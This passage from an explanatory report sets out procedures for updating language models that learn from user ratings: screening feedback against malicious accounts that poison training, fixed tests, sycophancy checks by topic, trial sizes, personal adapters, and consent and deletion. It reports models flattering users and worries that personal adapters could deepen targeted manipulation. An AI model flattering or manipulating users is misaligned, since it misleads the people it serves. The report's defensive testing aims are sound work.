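A developer can limit how many ratings each account contributes to training, but the limit has to be low. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's prompts at 200 per customer, and the same cap on ratings would let in every malicious example from the first of these tests. One person can also open several accounts, so the developer should look for clusters of similar prompts with the same unusual ratings.

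### A release procedure

These cases suggest the following procedure for a model that learns from its users:

1. Screen the feedback. Keep only conversations from users who have agreed to training, remove identifying details, cap each account's contribution and have a person check suspicious clusters.
2. Run fixed tests that never enter the training data. They should cover accuracy, safety, tool use and every serious fault found in earlier versions. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI built safety tests around cases that existing models still handled badly.
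3. Test for sycophancy with an empty conversation, a long one and a memory profile, and report the results by topic. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a 2026 post quoted by the blogger Willison. An average over all topics would hide such differences.
4. Limit the change. Hold the update if a reward model prefers its replies to the previous version's more than 65% of the time, or if reply length, emoji, farewells, questions or edits move outside a set range.
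5. Have experienced testers use the model, and give them the power to stop the release.
6. Try the model on a small share of users. Measure some outcomes that training did not target.
7. Release it in stages, keep monitoring, and keep an earlier version ready that has passed the same tests.

Meta's failed twelfth version shows how the limits in step 4 could work. The reward model that gave its replies a high win rate was trained on public conversations. A second, trained on internal testers' conversations, gave them a win rate of only 43.7%. A limit on the first model's win rate, or on the gap between the two, could have stopped the release before the public trial. Nie and colleagues now treat such a gap as a warning too, and aim for a win rate of about 60%.

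Software can handle the screening, the fixed tests and the limits on every update, even on Cursor's five-hour cycle. Human review and the trial take longer, so a developer might run them once a week on the latest version.

Frequent updates also risk slow drift. Suppose a developer releases four updates a day and each makes the model 0.5% more sycophantic. Each update would pass a test that allows a 2% rise over the previous version, but after a week the model would be 15% more sycophantic. The tests should therefore compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

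In an emergency, changing the system prompt is faster than rolling back the model, but OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 system card that prompts have a more limited effect than training. A model that passes every test may still fail in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### How large the trial has to be

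If we assume, as before, that 10% of conversations had dissatisfied follow-ups to start with, Cursor's 3.13% fall would bring the new version's rate to 9.687%, a difference of about three conversations in a thousand.

Let $p_c$ be the current rate, $p_t$ the new one and $n$ the number of conversations in each arm of the test. By the standard formula, which Han and colleagues also use, the standard error of the difference is

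$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)}{n}}$$

With the same error risks as in the earlier calculations, the difference should be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\big[p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)\big]}{(p_c - p_t)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0900 + 0.0875)}{0.00313^2} \approx 142{,}000$$

conversations per arm. (The earlier figure of 144,000 used the 10% rate for both versions.) The table shows how quickly this number falls for larger changes.

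| Relative fall in dissatisfied follow-ups | Conversations per arm | Time at 10,000 a day per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 million | 140 days |
| 3.13% | 142,000 | 14 days |
| 10% | 13,500 | 32 hours |
| 20% | 3,200 | 8 hours |

A service that gives each arm 10% of its traffic needs 100,000 conversations a day to match the last column. A small service therefore cannot check each minor improvement before the next update, and would do better to test several together.

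The formula treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes ten conversations with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test needs 1.9 times as many conversations, or about 270,000 per arm.

Detecting rare harms also requires large trials. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. To detect a 50% rise in that rate, a trial would need about 112,000 users per arm and a reliable way to recognise the signs. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress when it received the first disturbing reports in March 2025. Adding users would not have helped a test that measured only whether people liked the replies and came back. Counting dissatisfied follow-ups has the same weakness, since flattery could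 reduce them.

### Testing a change made for one user

An adapter or a set of notes that serves one person cannot be tested in such a trial. One user sending 20 messages a day would need 39 years to supply enough conversations for both arms, even if each message counted as a conversation.

The developer can instead test the change on choices by the same user that were left out of training, as Shenfeld and colleagues did with their volunteers. The software would occasionally show the user two unlabelled replies, one from the shared model and one from the personal version. With 15 such pairs, the personal version has to win at least 12 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If the user prefers it 67% of the time, the average in that experiment, it will reach 12 wins only 22% of the time.

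One user's choices can therefore reveal a large improvement or a clear failure, but few smaller changes. Choices pooled from thousands of users can show whether the training method works in general. If it does, the developer could keep each user's personal version unless that user's results are bad.

Held-out choices measure only what the user likes, so a user who enjoys flattery will choose the flattering version. Williams and colleagues expect user-specific adapters to make targeted manipulation worse, because they personalise more finely than a shared model. Each personal version therefore also needs tests that do not depend on the user's approval, run with that user's notes in the context. One simple test is to ask the same factual question twice, with the user leaning towards a different answer each time, and check that the facts in the reply stay the same even if the tone changes.

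Testing every adapter can cost more than training it. At the earlier rate of an eighth of a cent per reply, a test with 500 replies costs about 63 cents per user, or $625,000 for a million users, which is far too expensive to run every night. A nightly test with 20 replies would cost $25,000, and the developer could save the full test for new adapters and large changes. Some testing has to continue, because models that train themselves nightly can look successful for a week and then decline.

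### Consent and deletion

A rating is of little use without the conversation it refers to, which may include details of an illness, a family quarrel or an employer's code. Someone who clicks thumbs-down has not necessarily agreed to let annotators read that conversation. A developer should ask separately for permission to save notes, to train a personal adapter and to train the shared model, because many users may want saved notes but not want their conversations used to train the shared model.

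According to Nie and colleagues, Meta uses rules and models to check conversations for high-risk identifiers before annotation or training. Such filters reduce the risk but do not replace consent, because a rare illness and the name of a small town can together identify a person who is never named.

Few people may use a delete button. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants could remove any exchange from the data, and six people removed 14 exchanges. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to share their chats, so other users might remove more. Even so, the default setting probably matters more than the button.

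A developer can erase a note or a personal adapter, along with its backups, when a user asks for their data to be deleted. Deleting data from shared weights is harder, because removing a conversation from the dataset does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Periodic RLHF removes that effect at the next retraining if both the reward model and the policy restart from weights that were not trained on the conversation. Online RLHF may carry the effect forward indefinitely. A developer who updates a model every few hours should therefore restart from clean weights at regular intervals and tell users how long deletion takes. Versions kept for rollback also need an expiry date, since they may still reflect conversations that users have since deleted.
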